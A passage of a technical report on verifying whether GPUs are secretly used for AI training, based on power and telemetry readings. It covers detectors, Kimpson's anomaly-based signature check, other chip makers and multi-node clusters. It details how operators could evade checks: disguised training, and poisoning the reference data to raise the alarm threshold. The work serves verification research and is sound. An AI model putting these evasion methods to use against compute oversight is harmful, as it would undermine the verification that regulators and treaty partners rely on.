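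Operators already change settings such as power limits and clock speeds. Wang and colleagues found that some of the H100 machines they rented had power limits of 525–599 watts, below the chip's maximum of 700. A machine with two A100s ran its processor clock at 1,155 MHz instead of the usual 1,410. A loaded but inactive H100 drew 126 watts on most machines, but 78 watts on one with locked clocks. Testing a detector on a GPU model left out of its training would miss such differences if all the test machines used the default settings.

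### New work on familiar hardware

Rahman and Tajdari tested new workloads separately from new GPUs. They left out one undisguised workload at a time and fitted the detector to the rest. Accuracy on the omitted workload averaged 97.6%, compared with almost 100% on an omitted GPU. With about 90 such workloads, the 2.4% average error rate could mean a few errors on many of them, or about two that the detector gets wrong every time. In the second case, the detector would be useless to a provider whose main business resembled one of those two workloads.

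In this test, the training data still included runs on the same GPU models. Rahman and Tajdari don't report a test that leaves both a GPU model and a workload out of the training data, but a provider installing new chips to run new AI models would face both changes at once.

They also tested detectors on disguised training, which is a larger change in the work. A detector fitted only to ordinary work caught 36% of the windows when training ran at a reduced clock speed, and 11% when training kept the GPU lightly loaded. Adding examples of other disguises, but not the one being tested, to the detector's training data raised these rates to 98% and 59%. Honest operators can produce both conditions. The machines that Wang and colleagues rented had reduced limits for reasons unrelated to evasion, and a training job can leave its GPU underused while it waits for data. *Detecting Anomalies in Systems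 for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (2025) warns that low utilisation means little without a timeline of what the program was doing.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their detector on recordings of supply current in which either the disguise or the language model was new. Their hardest disguise mixes brief LoRA updates with a large amount of inference. The detector caught 48–88% of these recordings when the disguise was new, and 86–100% when only the language model was new. An unfamiliar way of running the computation was therefore harder to detect than an unfamiliar model. Adding a rule for the optimizer update raised detection of the new disguise to at least 98%.

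### Reusing a classifier on the same kind of GPU

Kimpson's study of November 2026 shows how much can go wrong with a detector even when the GPU model stays the same. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 in 62 runs over several days. All the AI work used the same small language model. The recordings include training alone, training disguised in five ways, prefill, decode, an idle GPU and non-AI programs. The disguise that was hardest to detect ran training and inference as separate processes on the same GPU, with the driver switching rapidly between them.

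Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published H200 recordings. Kimpson trained one on the ordinary recordings and the other on those plus recordings of disguised training. The table gives the share of Kimpson's windows that each classifier labelled as training.

| Work on the GPU | Fitted to ordinary recordings | Also fitted to disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 100% | 100% |
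| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, 25% target share | 100% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, 50% target share | 0% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, 75% target share | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers recognised plain training and decode perfectly, but one missed hidden training and the other classified every prefill window as training. The 50% run was harder than the other mixtures because neither process paused to keep to its share. The false alarms on prefill probably come from the disguised examples, many of which are mostly inference but are labelled "training". A verifier who tested only plain training and decode would have found no difference between the classifiers and missed both failures.

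Differences in measurement may explain part of this. Kimpson sampled the current less often than Gargiulo and Kulp, did not use the filter that normally removes frequencies too high to record properly, and used 25 features instead of their 30. The rebuilt classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.891 on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, below their 0.955. But Kimpson also made 300 recordings following their design, using the same GPU and probe as in the rest of the study. A classifier fitted to these recordings still flagged all the prefill and caught only 0.6% of the 50% mixture, so different workloads and recording sessions were enough to cause these errors.

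Kimpson then fitted a classifier to the small model's own decode, prefill and idle recordings, along with examples of training. It detected every window of training beside inference, including the 50% mixture, even though it had no examples of that disguise. Its false-positive rate was 1.5% on decode from a later day. A classifier can therefore work well on this GPU if it has examples of the GPU's normal work, but a verifier who builds the classifier elsewhere will not have them.

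### Checking against declared work

A signature check needs only local recordings of the work the operator declares. The GPU's quirks appear in both those recordings and later use, so the check doesn't have to transfer from one chip to another. The verifier also doesn't need to anticipate every way of disguising training, because hidden training has to resemble the declared work closely to escape detection.

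Kimpson used an isolation forest, here a collection of 500 trees that divide the recorded windows at random values of random features. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few divisions, while a typical one takes many. If a window needs *h* divisions on average across the trees, and *c* is the average expected for a random data set of that size, its score is

score = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

A window that needs the expected number of divisions scores 0.5, and more unusual windows score closer to 1. Kimpson fitted the forest to decode, prefill and idle windows, then used a separate set of 340 decode and idle windows to set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of them exceeded. The two sets together are the check's reference.

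The check flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9% of windows in each of the other disguises. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson also ran it continuously, raising an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, after a median delay of three seconds. On the declared work alone, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but almost all of that time was idle. The test day had less than half an hour of uninterrupted decode and no prefill, so the false alarm rate on a busy server remains very uncertain.

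The margin was also thin. The hardest mixture's lowest score was 0.658, and a different sample from the same calibration runs could have put the threshold as high as 0.641. A small change in the normal work or a slightly better disguise by the operator could close that gap.

An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The check was in alarm 99.8% of the time while non-AI programs ran, and it also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so changed no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. Such an alarm suits an agreement that requires operators to declare all their work. A cloud provider whose customers may run whatever they like would need a classifier or some other way to identify what caused the alarm.

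### When the reference is wrong

The reference must include every declared workload. When Kimpson left out prefill, the check flagged all prefill. With a reference made from decode alone, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. These failures are disruptive, but the verifier can't miss them.

A small change to that second reference made the check fail silently. Kimpson still fitted the forest to decode alone, but included idle windows in the data used to set the threshold. The forest had not been trained on idle windows and gave them high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the check missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so from the outside it looked like a working check.

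A verifier can expose this failure by running some known training and seeing whether the check flags it. The faulty check flagged 0.17% of such windows, while the working one flagged all of them. But this test can miss deliberate tampering. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold reduced detection of the hardest mixture to zero. The threshold is set so that only the top 5% of windows exceed it, and the 18 made up just over 5% of the enlarged set, so the threshold rose. The check still flagged more than 99% of plain training, so a test with plain training would not have exposed the tampering. The known training must therefore be about as hard to detect as the training the operator might hide.

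Detection suffers similarly when the recordings used to fit the forest to normal activity include AI training. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of those recordings, the check no longer flagged any windows from another full fine-tuning run, though it still caught all the LoRA training. So a successful test with one kind of training doesn't show that the check can detect another.

The verifier must make sure that no training takes place during the recording, which is difficult because the operator controls the software on the machine. Kimpson likens the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors have to establish that a reference item is genuine before they compare warheads with it. Baker and colleagues suggested recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware, which would make tampering harder, but the recordings would still have to be valid for the operator's chips.

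Recording time grows with the number of workloads. Kimpson's reference for one small model took nearly an hour and a half to record, of which almost an hour was decode and prefill. If every model needed as much decode and prefill recording, an operator serving 50 models would need about 48 hours of supervised recording on each GPU. Sharing a reference between GPUs of the same type would greatly reduce this, but nobody has shown that it works. Kimpson had only one H200, and variation between cards could bring back part of the transfer problem that the check was meant to avoid.

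### From one day to the next

Power use varies even when the same job runs again on the same GPU. Wang and colleagues repeated one inference setup three times on an H200. Average power agreed within 0.7%, but the steepest changes in power ranged from 52 to 61 watts per second, a spread of 17%. Measurements of identical jobs will therefore vary more for a detector that relies on sharp rises and falls than for one that relies on averages.

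The earlier detection studies held out GPUs, workloads or language models, but not days. Kimpson separated the recordings by day. The full reference flagged only five of 850 decode windows across four sessions. Each was the first window of its run, which may reflect the job starting up. However, three of the five decode runs had helped to build the reference, so the fairer figure is the 0.6% of windows flagged in the two runs on the test day.

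A reference from a single session did much worse. Kimpson built three such references, each from ten windows spread over about four minutes of one decode run. On average, the check flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days. It also flagged 11% of the remaining windows from the same run, so a good part of the problem was that ten windows are too few to describe even one session. The other 18 percentage points reflect differences between sessions, though the recording protocol was not the same for all three runs. For two runs made two days apart with the same protocol, a reference from either run flagged 22% of the windows from the other. Recording over several days helps, but the verifier must then return to the machine or supervise it for longer.

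Surprisingly, the idle GPU was less stable than decode. With the full reference, the check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% on the following day, when Kimpson recorded the windows that set the threshold. An idle GPU draws little current, and without the usual filter, high-frequency noise may have dominated the signal. The high idle scores on the following day also raised the threshold, which helps explain why so few decode windows exceeded it on the test day. With a quieter idle recording, the same check might have produced more false positives on decode.

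Kimpson recorded disguised training under a lowered power limit but did not record declared work under one, so it is unclear whether changing the limit would make permitted inference look suspicious. The decode recordings also cover only five days. A verifier who wanted to rely on one reference for months would need to know how well it still works after a driver update, since driver updates have already changed what the power reading measures on some NVIDIA GPUs.

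## Would it work on chips from AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei?

Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson tested their training detectors only on NVIDIA hardware. About a third of the world's AI computing power comes from other companies' chips, which report different readings, use different links and often schedule work differently.

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as NVIDIA's H100 counts as two (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). In the table, the shares for 2022–2025 are sums of Epoch's quarterly estimates. They include a March 2026 correction that cut the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million (Epoch AI, *Changelog*). The shares for the last quarter of 2025 come from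 Voronoi's infographic *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Maker | Share of computing power sold, 2022 to late 2025 | Share shipped in the last quarter of 2025 | A recent chip and its rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 66% | 66% | B300, 1,400 watts |
| Google | 18% | 22% | TPU v7, 960 watts |
| Amazon | 7% | 5% | Trainium2, 500 watts |
| AMD | 6% | 5% | MI355X, 1,400 watts |
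| Huawei | 4% | 3% | Ascend 910C, 700 watts |

These rough figures are based on specifications, not measured performance, and they exclude smaller makers and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

The gap matters more for some AI developers than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Anthropic together accounted for 45% of that. DeepMind trains and serves its models on Google's TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and Epoch AI considers it plausible in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that Trainium2 made up over half of Anthropic's fleet. If DeepMind runs almost entirely on TPUs, an NVIDIA-only detector would miss 35–45% of the five developers'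 computing power, including nearly all of DeepMind's. OpenAI, by contrast, mostly uses NVIDIA chips.

Developers have already trained large models on all three main alternatives to GPUs. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, lists TPUs as the training hardware. Amazon's 2024 technical report on its Nova models lists Trainium chips alongside NVIDIA's A100 and H100. In 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, although it was not among the world's strongest models.

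### Chips for training and chips for serving

Sales figures do not show how much of this hardware trains models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between inference and research, which includes training, while Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. Both companies can move at least some chips from one use to the other, so a verifier could not rely on a one-time list of the chips in a building to determine how many are used for training.

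Amazon designed its Inferentia chips for serving, and GO Markets, a broker, reports that Google is splitting its next generation of TPUs into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. A large training run on serving chips is unlikely but probably possible, because the backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which any inference chip performs well. Limited memory, slower links or missing software would make training inefficient, so a verifier might reasonably monitor these chips less closely, but not ignore them.

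The mix of chip makers is different in China, where Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports growing roles for Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon. Their output is still small by world standards. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than NVIDIA. But a verifier checking an agreement between the United States and China would have to deal with at least four Chinese makers, and if its detector covered only NVIDIA chips, the Chinese chips would be an obvious place to hide a training run.

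### What each maker's tools report

The next table outlines the makers' standard monitoring tools as of 2025. The makers revise these tools often. Detailed profilers collect more data, but they can slow the workload too much for continuous use.

| Tool | Power | Utilisation | Memory | Traffic between chips | Sampling interval | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NVML | Watts, and total energy on recent chips | Share of time any program was running | Amount in use | PCIe; separate counters for NVLink | New power reading about every 0.1 seconds | Usually anyone with access to the machine |
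| AMD SMI | Watts and total energy | Activity of the compute engine | Amount in use | PCIe and direct links between GPUs | Milliseconds possible | Usually anyone with access to the machine |
| Google's TPU monitoring | Not among the standard customer readings | Share of time busy, and share of peak arithmetic | Amount in use | Mainly transfer delays | One minute in Google's cloud dashboard; shorter with tools on the machine | Customer, except for power |
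| AWS Neuron Monitor | No reading in watts | Percentage for each core | Amount in use | Not in the standard output | Set by the user, in seconds | Customer |
| Huawei's npu-smi | Watts | Percentage for the AI cores | Amount in use | Through a separate tool | On request | Usually anyone with access to the machine |

Memory use is the only one of these quantities that all five tools report in much the same form. Rahman and Tajdari's detector relies heavily on power, but customers who rent TPUs or Trainium get incomplete power readings or none. Google and Amazon presumably measure power, so they could run a power-based detector on their own clouds. An outside verifier would depend on them for the readings, and both companies also develop AI models.

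Detection also depends on a site's rules. On Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, administrators sample the counters every ten seconds and users cannot change the rate, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025). Ten one-second training steps could pass between two readings.

Perlmutter's system also uses DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager), an NVIDIA tool that reports NVLink traffic and the activity of the GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding such readings. This would probably help on NVIDIA hardware, but it would make the detector depend more on counters that other chip makers define differently or don't offer.

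### One word, several kinds of utilisation

The term "utilisation" can mislead because it has several definitions, even within NVIDIA. Cankur and colleagues list two of NVIDIA's. DCGM's GPU utilisation, like NVML's, is the share of time during which any program was running. Its "SM active" figure is the share of time each multiprocessor (a group of the GPU's processing cores) had work assigned to it, averaged over all the multiprocessors, and it includes work stalled while waiting for memory. Some profilers use a third definition, the amount of computation as a percentage of the most the chip can sustain.

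Suppose an A100 runs a program for 0.8 seconds out of one. While it runs, the program occupies 54 of the 108 multiprocessors, each working at half its peak rate. The three definitions then give:

- time busy = 80%
- multiprocessors active = 80% × 54/108 = 40%
- share of peak computation = 40% × 1/2 = 20%

The first figure would meet a detector's rule such as "utilisation above 60%", but the other two would not. No fixed conversion factor would solve this, because the ratio between the figures depends on the work. During decode, a GPU might keep every multiprocessor occupied for the whole second while doing 3% of the arithmetic it is capable of. The three definitions would then give 100%, 100% and 3%, making the first figure 33 times the third instead of four times, as in the earlier example.

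For the same reason, features built from ratios give little protection here. They cancel out a difference in scale only when it is the same for every kind of work.

*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs on AMD's MI300X and NVIDIA's A100, but does not compare utilisation across the two because the makers' profilers calculate it differently. Instead, it compares each program only with others measured on the same maker's chips. A training detector that took this approach would need separate reference data for each maker.

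### Evidence from AMD

*Minos* predicts how a program's power and speed will respond to a cap on the GPU's clock by finding a known program that behaves similarly. It wasn't designed to detect training, but its measurements include both training and inference on the MI300X, so they give some idea of the data a detector would have.

Jain and colleagues queried AMD's power readings every one to two milliseconds. The standard reading turned out to be an average over several milliseconds, so they calculated power from the change in the GPU's running total of energy:

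power ≈ change in energy ÷ time between readings

This was noisy, so they smoothed it by averaging each value with the one before. Noise is hard to avoid over such short intervals, because if each energy reading can be off by up to *e*, the calculated power can be off by up to 2*e* divided by the interval. Lengthening the interval from one millisecond to 20 would cut this maximum error twentyfold.

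Twenty milliseconds is also the length of the averages that Gargiulo and Kulp use to find the optimizer update in an NVIDIA GPU's supply current. AMD's built-in counter might therefore be fast enough to show an update that NVIDIA's ten power readings a second would often miss. Jain and colleagues did not look for one, so this still needs testing. If it works, a detector designed for AMD could be better than one carried over from NVIDIA, which would ignore most of the detail in AMD's readings.

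When AMD's MI300X ran a language model with 8 billion weights, prefill and decode were clearly visible as phases with very different power behaviour. Prefill lasted about one second and decode a little over two. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast on NVIDIA GPUs, so this result is direct evidence that it carries over to at least one other maker's chips.

The overall distribution of power was much less useful for recognising training. Jain and colleagues took every moment at which a GPU drew at least half its rated power and sorted these readings into bands, each a tenth of the rated power wide. They then grouped programs with similar distributions:

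- Training runs for a language model and an image classifier both fell into a "mixed" group.
- So did some runs of language-model inference, along with molecular dynamics and protein-folding programs.
- Other inference runs fell into a "high-spike" group, and some of those with the 8-billion-weight model into a "low-spike" one.

This is unsurprising because the method discards the order of the readings, so a training step and a random shuffle of the same readings would give identical results. A detector will probably need to use the pattern over time on AMD hardware, as on NVIDIA's.

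*Minos* also offers tentative evidence that some findings carry over between makers. Jain and colleagues measured utilisation on NVIDIA GPUs but tested clock caps on AMD ones. They appear to have used similarities between programs on NVIDIA's A100 to predict how much those programs would slow down on AMD's MI300X, with an average error of 3%. So programs that resemble each other on one maker's chips may also do so on another's, even when the raw figures are not comparable. Their broader conclusion that the classifications hold when the GPU maker changes goes beyond this evidence, because they ran the power classification only on AMD and the utilisation classification only on NVIDIA.

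### What should carry over

Training consists of the same steps on any chip, which is some reason to expect a detector developed on one chip to work on others. What follows is inferred from how training works, except where measurements are stated.

The repeated training step should be the signal that carries over best to other chips, and there is published evidence of it for TPUs. *Balance of Power* (2025), by Google engineers Gan and Ranganathan, describes large swings in power when many machine-learning chips work in sync. It also describes a change to the TPU's compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip, that reduces these swings by spreading activity more evenly over time. An operator can therefore shrink the signal for ordinary engineering reasons.

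Gradient exchange should also show up on other makers' chips, but its trace will vary more, because each maker uses its own links between chips and faster links would shorten the pause it causes. A detector that looks for this traffic would need each maker's link counters, which the standard tools report inconsistently.

Memory speed should limit the optimizer update on all of these chips. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. If every value takes four bytes, an update reads four values (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes three back, moving 28 bytes. The update performs perhaps 15 arithmetic operations, or about half an operation per byte. In the time it takes to move a byte, an A100 can perform about 12 ordinary 32-bit operations and an MI300X about 31, so both would spend nearly all of the update waiting for memory.

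The same figures give a rough length for the update. For a model with *P* weights on a chip that moves *B* bytes per second,

update time ≈ 28*P* ÷ *B*

With 7 billion weights, the update would take about 41 milliseconds on NVIDIA's H200 and 37 on AMD's MI300X, so a detector tuned to one might well find the update on the other. On AMD's MI355X, whose memory moves 8 trillion bytes per second, it would take about 25 milliseconds. If eight MI300X chips shared the work equally, it would take about 5 milliseconds, and Gargiulo and Kulp's 20-millisecond average would blur the dip with the work on either side of it. The update happens on all these chips, but the detector's settings may need to change with memory speed and the number of chips.

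Dependence on memory alone doesn't identify training, because Cankur and colleagues classified 81% of 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter as limited by memory. The update is distinctive because it follows a long stretch of heavy computation in the cycle.

### What probably won't

Absolute power is where chips differ most clearly. 500 watts is the rated maximum for a Trainium2 but about a third of the rated maximum for a B300. Jain and colleagues found that an MI300X draws about 170 watts when nearly idle, more than the 78–126 watts that Wang and colleagues measured on inactive H100s.

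Dividing by each chip's rated power solves only part of the problem. When Jain and colleagues ran the same language model on two AMD chips, power peaked at 450 watts on the MI210, about 1.5 times its 300-watt rating, and at 1,290 watts on the MI300X, about 1.7 times its 750-watt rating. If two chips from one maker differ this much, a detector should not rely on fixed fractions of rated power across several makers.

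Fast fluctuations may be even less portable. Every GPU constantly adjusts its clock and voltage to stay within its power limit, and makers do not publish how. Jain and colleagues describe firmware that acts about once a millisecond, with separate circuits for sharper spikes. Such firmware could leave a trace near 1,000 cycles per second, well inside the range that Gargiulo and Kulp's probe covers. Some of their frequency features may therefore reflect how NVIDIA manages power. Those features could change or disappear on another maker's chip, which recordings from a single GPU cannot test.

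Compilers for TPUs and Trainium usually plan the work in advance for inputs of fixed size, while GPUs leave more of the scheduling to the hardware. This could make training steps more regular and easier to recognise. It could also make inference more regular, since a server that pads every batch to a fixed size repeats nearly the same calculation each time. A detector that learned on GPUs to treat regularity as a sign of training might then produce more false alarms on TPUs. Recording training and inference on the same TPUs would show which effect is larger.

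### Adapting a detector to a new maker

One approach is to convert each maker's counters into common quantities before the detector uses them. Average power over one second is a good candidate on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, since both can report total energy and the verifier can choose the interval. Memory use as a share of capacity is another. Utilisation is a poor candidate unless both makers document the same definition. Missing counters are a bigger obstacle, because Rahman and Tajdari's detector needs all nine of its readings and the standard TPU tools supply only some of them. The verifier would have to refit the detector without the missing readings, and the original's accuracy on NVIDIA GPUs would be weak evidence of how well the new version works.

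Another approach is to record some labelled runs on the new chips and refit the detector. Renting the chips need not cost much. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives a price of $2.70 an hour for one of Google's TPU v6e chips. At that price, a hundred three-minute runs on eight chips would take 40 chip-hours and cost about $108. However, a renter would not receive the power readings that Google can collect, so the detector might be weaker than the hardware allows.

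Testing a refitted detector on only a few runs also leaves its false-alarm rate uncertain. If it raises no false alarms in *n* independent runs of permitted work, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 10% for 30 runs. The runs must also cover the relevant settings, because in *Minos* the same language model moved from one power group to another when its settings changed. Jain and colleagues found that their predictions were less reliable for a new program that was very different from every program they had measured. A training detector could similarly report "unknown" when a signal resembles nothing in its reference data. This would avoid some confident mistakes, but someone would have to investigate the unknowns.

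Kimpson's signature check, a variant of this approach, needs recordings of permitted work only. It should depend less on the chip maker, but the verifier would still need to choose features and set a threshold for each type of chip.

The remaining option is an outside meter, which measures the same physical quantity on every maker's hardware without relying on the maker's software. This avoids disagreements over definitions, but the signal still depends on the chip's own power management and on any smoothing by the operator. The meter may also be harder to attach. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around one GPU's supply cable, but an MI300X draws power through connectors on a board it shares with other GPUs. The verifier might have to measure the whole server, which would combine the signals of eight chips.

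Refitting is probably the most practical choice for a cloud provider, which can already read its own chips and run as many labelled jobs as it needs. A verifier who has to check several makers' hardware, and who does not trust the operator's software, has more reason to combine an outside meter with local recordings of permitted work. That combination would need testing on at least one TPU, Trainium or Ascend system before anyone relied on it there.

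## What changes when training spans many machines?

Developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of servers and can divide the work among the chips in several ways. The division affects when each GPU computes and waits, and which cables carry its data. A single server can reproduce only some of these patterns.

### One model on 1,024 GPUs

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers on 1,024 of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs, in 128 nodes of eight. Each training step uses 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens. The developer combines three forms of parallelism:

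- Tensor parallelism splits every layer among the eight GPUs of a node.
- Pipeline parallelism puts ten layers on each of eight nodes, so one copy of the model occupies 64 GPUs.
- Data parallelism runs 16 copies of the model side by side, each on its own 64 texts.

With tensor parallelism, the GPUs in a node must combine their partial results, usually twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, for a total of 40 exchanges for each group of texts that passes through the node. The pauses during these exchanges are so short that a power reading taken once a second averages over them, though a current probe might resolve them. Inference on a large model splits the layers in the same way and needs the same exchanges in its forward pass, so these pauses alone don't indicate training.

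Pipeline parallelism causes longer waits. The nodes work like an assembly line, and each copy's texts pass along it in small groups called micro-batches. With *p* stages of equal speed, *m* micro-batches and a simple schedule, each GPU is idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With eight pipeline stages, GPUs are idle for 10% of each step when a micro-batch holds one text and 30% when it holds four. The first node waits in the middle of the step, until gradients start coming back, while the last node waits at the beginning and the end. Two GPUs on the same job can therefore have differently shaped power signatures.

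In data parallelism, the 16 copies average their gradients at the end of each step. Each GPU holds about 1.1 billion weights, or 2.2 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. In a ring exchange, a common way of averaging in which each GPU passes data to its neighbour, every GPU sends

2 × (15/16) × 2.2 ≈ 4.1 gigabytes

The time this exchange takes depends on the network. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes machines with eight links of 400 gigabits per second each, on which the exchange would take about 0.08 seconds. Go, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, used clusters with 100 gigabits per second between nodes. If all eight GPUs in a node shared that connection, the exchange would take 2.6 seconds. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second, the computation in one step would take about 4.3 seconds.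 The exchange would therefore take up 2% of the step on the fast network and 38% on the slow one, if the developer did not overlap it with computation. The dip used to detect training across a cluster thus depends partly on the cluster's network.

Expert parallelism is a fourth option, for "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The developer spreads the experts over different GPUs, which then exchange tokens at every mixture-of-experts layer. GPUs whose experts receive more tokens are busier than others. Go and colleagues found that GPUs training ordinary models spent more than half their working time on computation, whereas communication dominated for mixture-of-experts models. Serving these models requires the same routing.

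The optimizer update gets shorter as more GPUs share it. At the earlier estimate of 28 bytes per weight, each H200 in this layout would need 6.4 milliseconds for its share. Many developers also divide the update among the copies of the model, as Go and colleagues did for most of their models, which would cut the time to 0.4 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for finding the update averages over 20 milliseconds, so it would almost certainly miss a dip this short.

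Waiting for gradients could produce a longer dip in current instead, but the rule also screens out idle pauses, so it might reject this dip too. A GPU waiting for the network still runs a communication program, so its current may differ from an idle GPU's. No published recording shows whether the rule would accept the dip.

### Traffic inside and between nodes

On the NVIDIA systems that Go and colleagues measured, GPUs in the same node communicate over NVLink. Data bound for another node travels over PCIe to a network card, then over InfiniBand, a fast network. Most of the traffic stays within the node. In *MonkeyTree*, Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026) calculated the traffic for one training step of a 70-billion-weight Llama model on 128 GPUs. Tensor parallelism accounted for 35.8 terabytes, all within nodes. Data parallelism sent 840 gigabytes over the network, and pipeline parallelism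 sent 48 gigabytes. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a Huawei paper on network design, attributes about 97% of training traffic to tensor parallelism and a related method that splits long texts.

A monitor on the network switches would therefore miss about 98% of the traffic in the Llama example. The remaining 2% includes the exchange of gradients between copies of the model, which inference doesn't need.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector reads PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic, so it misses most of the gradient exchange on a single server with NVLink. On a cluster, part of the exchange crosses PCIe on its way to the network card, so the PCIe counter registers it. This could make training easier to recognise, but only after someone refits the detector with recordings from several nodes. A detector fitted to single servers may have learned to associate heavy PCIe traffic with something else, such as loading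 data.

Each PCIe reading covers only 20 milliseconds, so on the fast network, about 2% of readings taken once a second would catch the 0.08-second exchange, and roughly half of all 30-second windows would miss it. On the slow network, more than a third of readings would catch it. Pipeline parallelism also makes the readings differ between GPUs, because Go and colleagues found that its traffic was concentrated on the GPUs at the boundaries between stages.

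### What tests on eight GPUs can establish

In 72 of Rahman and Tajdari's 224 undisguised multi-GPU training runs, each GPU held a full copy of the model. The other 152 runs trained models with 7 to 70 billion weights, which the GPUs divided among themselves and gathered when needed. Rahman and Tajdari also tried four ways of disguising multi-GPU training. A detector trained without examples of any disguise caught between 72% and 100% of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. When they added examples of other disguises to the detector's training data, it caught at least 99.6% of the training under each disguise they had left out.

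These results are good evidence that training remains recognisable when GPUs share the work and wait for each other over NVLink. Some of the signal should carry over to larger clusters, because each GPU still performs forward and backward passes. But the tests include no waits for a network between servers, and the multi-GPU runs don't appear to include a pipeline across nodes.

Training steps may also last longer on a large cluster. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses step times of one to ten seconds. If a step takes ten seconds, a five-second window would cover only half of it, so Rahman and Tajdari's high accuracy with such windows might not hold. A 30-second window would still cover at least three steps, so it is the safer choice for a first test on a cluster.

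### Power measurements across several nodes

The most direct public evidence comes from benchmark runs that Sustainable Metal Cloud submitted to MLPerf, an industry competition. The company recorded the power draw of each eight-GPU node about every two seconds, and Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) analysed the runs in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*. The Llama runs in the table used LoRA.

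| Training run | Nodes | Duration | Average power per node | Highest power | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 1 | 30 minutes | 6.78 kW | 7.32 kW | 1.05 kW | 15% |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 8 | 5 minutes | 7.73 kW | 8.73 kW | 1.11 kW | 14% |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 64 | 2 minutes | 5.91 kW | 8.76 kW | 1.52 kW | 26% |
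| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 64 | 57 minutes | 7.67 kW | 8.45 kW | 0.73 kW | 10% |

The last column is the coefficient of variation, one of the features Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses. It barely changed between one node and eight. The two 64-node runs had the highest and lowest values, so the number of nodes can't be the main cause of the differences. The Llama run on 64 nodes lasted only about two minutes, so its start-up phase probably accounts for much of its variation.

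During the eight-node Llama run, power followed a square wave, with high plateaus and sudden drops. Some drops occurred on all eight nodes together, and others on a single node. Newkirk and colleagues attribute the shared drops to the machines synchronising or moving weights and data, and the single-node drops to GPUs waiting for results from elsewhere. The shared drops are evidence that the nodes move in lockstep, but one reading every two seconds is too infrequent to show individual gradient exchanges reliably. The visible drops may be longer pauses, for example to evaluate the model.

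An image classifier trained on eight nodes drew steady power after startup, with little difference between nodes, much like a physics simulation. Its steps were probably too short for the meter to resolve. Not all multi-node training therefore shows the square wave, at least at this sampling rate. A detector that required it would miss such jobs, though the models that most concern regulators are closer to Llama than to a small image classifier.

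Go and colleagues measured training on 64 H100s in eight nodes, 32 H200s in four nodes and four nodes of AMD MI250s. The same chips running the same model drew different amounts of power depending on how the model was split across them. Deep pipelines tended to raise peak power, while heavy use of tensor parallelism lowered power and increased communication. One experiment placed a single GPU in each of four nodes, so even tensor-parallel traffic had to cross the network. Communication then took more than ten times as long as with pipeline parallelism alone.

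A GPU's position in the server also mattered, because cooling air reached the front GPUs first. Those at the rear ran up to 27% hotter and slowed down to avoid overheating. On the AMD machines, temperatures differed by 5–10 °C even between the two halves of one package. Rahman and Tajdari do not list temperature among the levels removed from their second stage, so a GPU's position in the airflow could affect the result.

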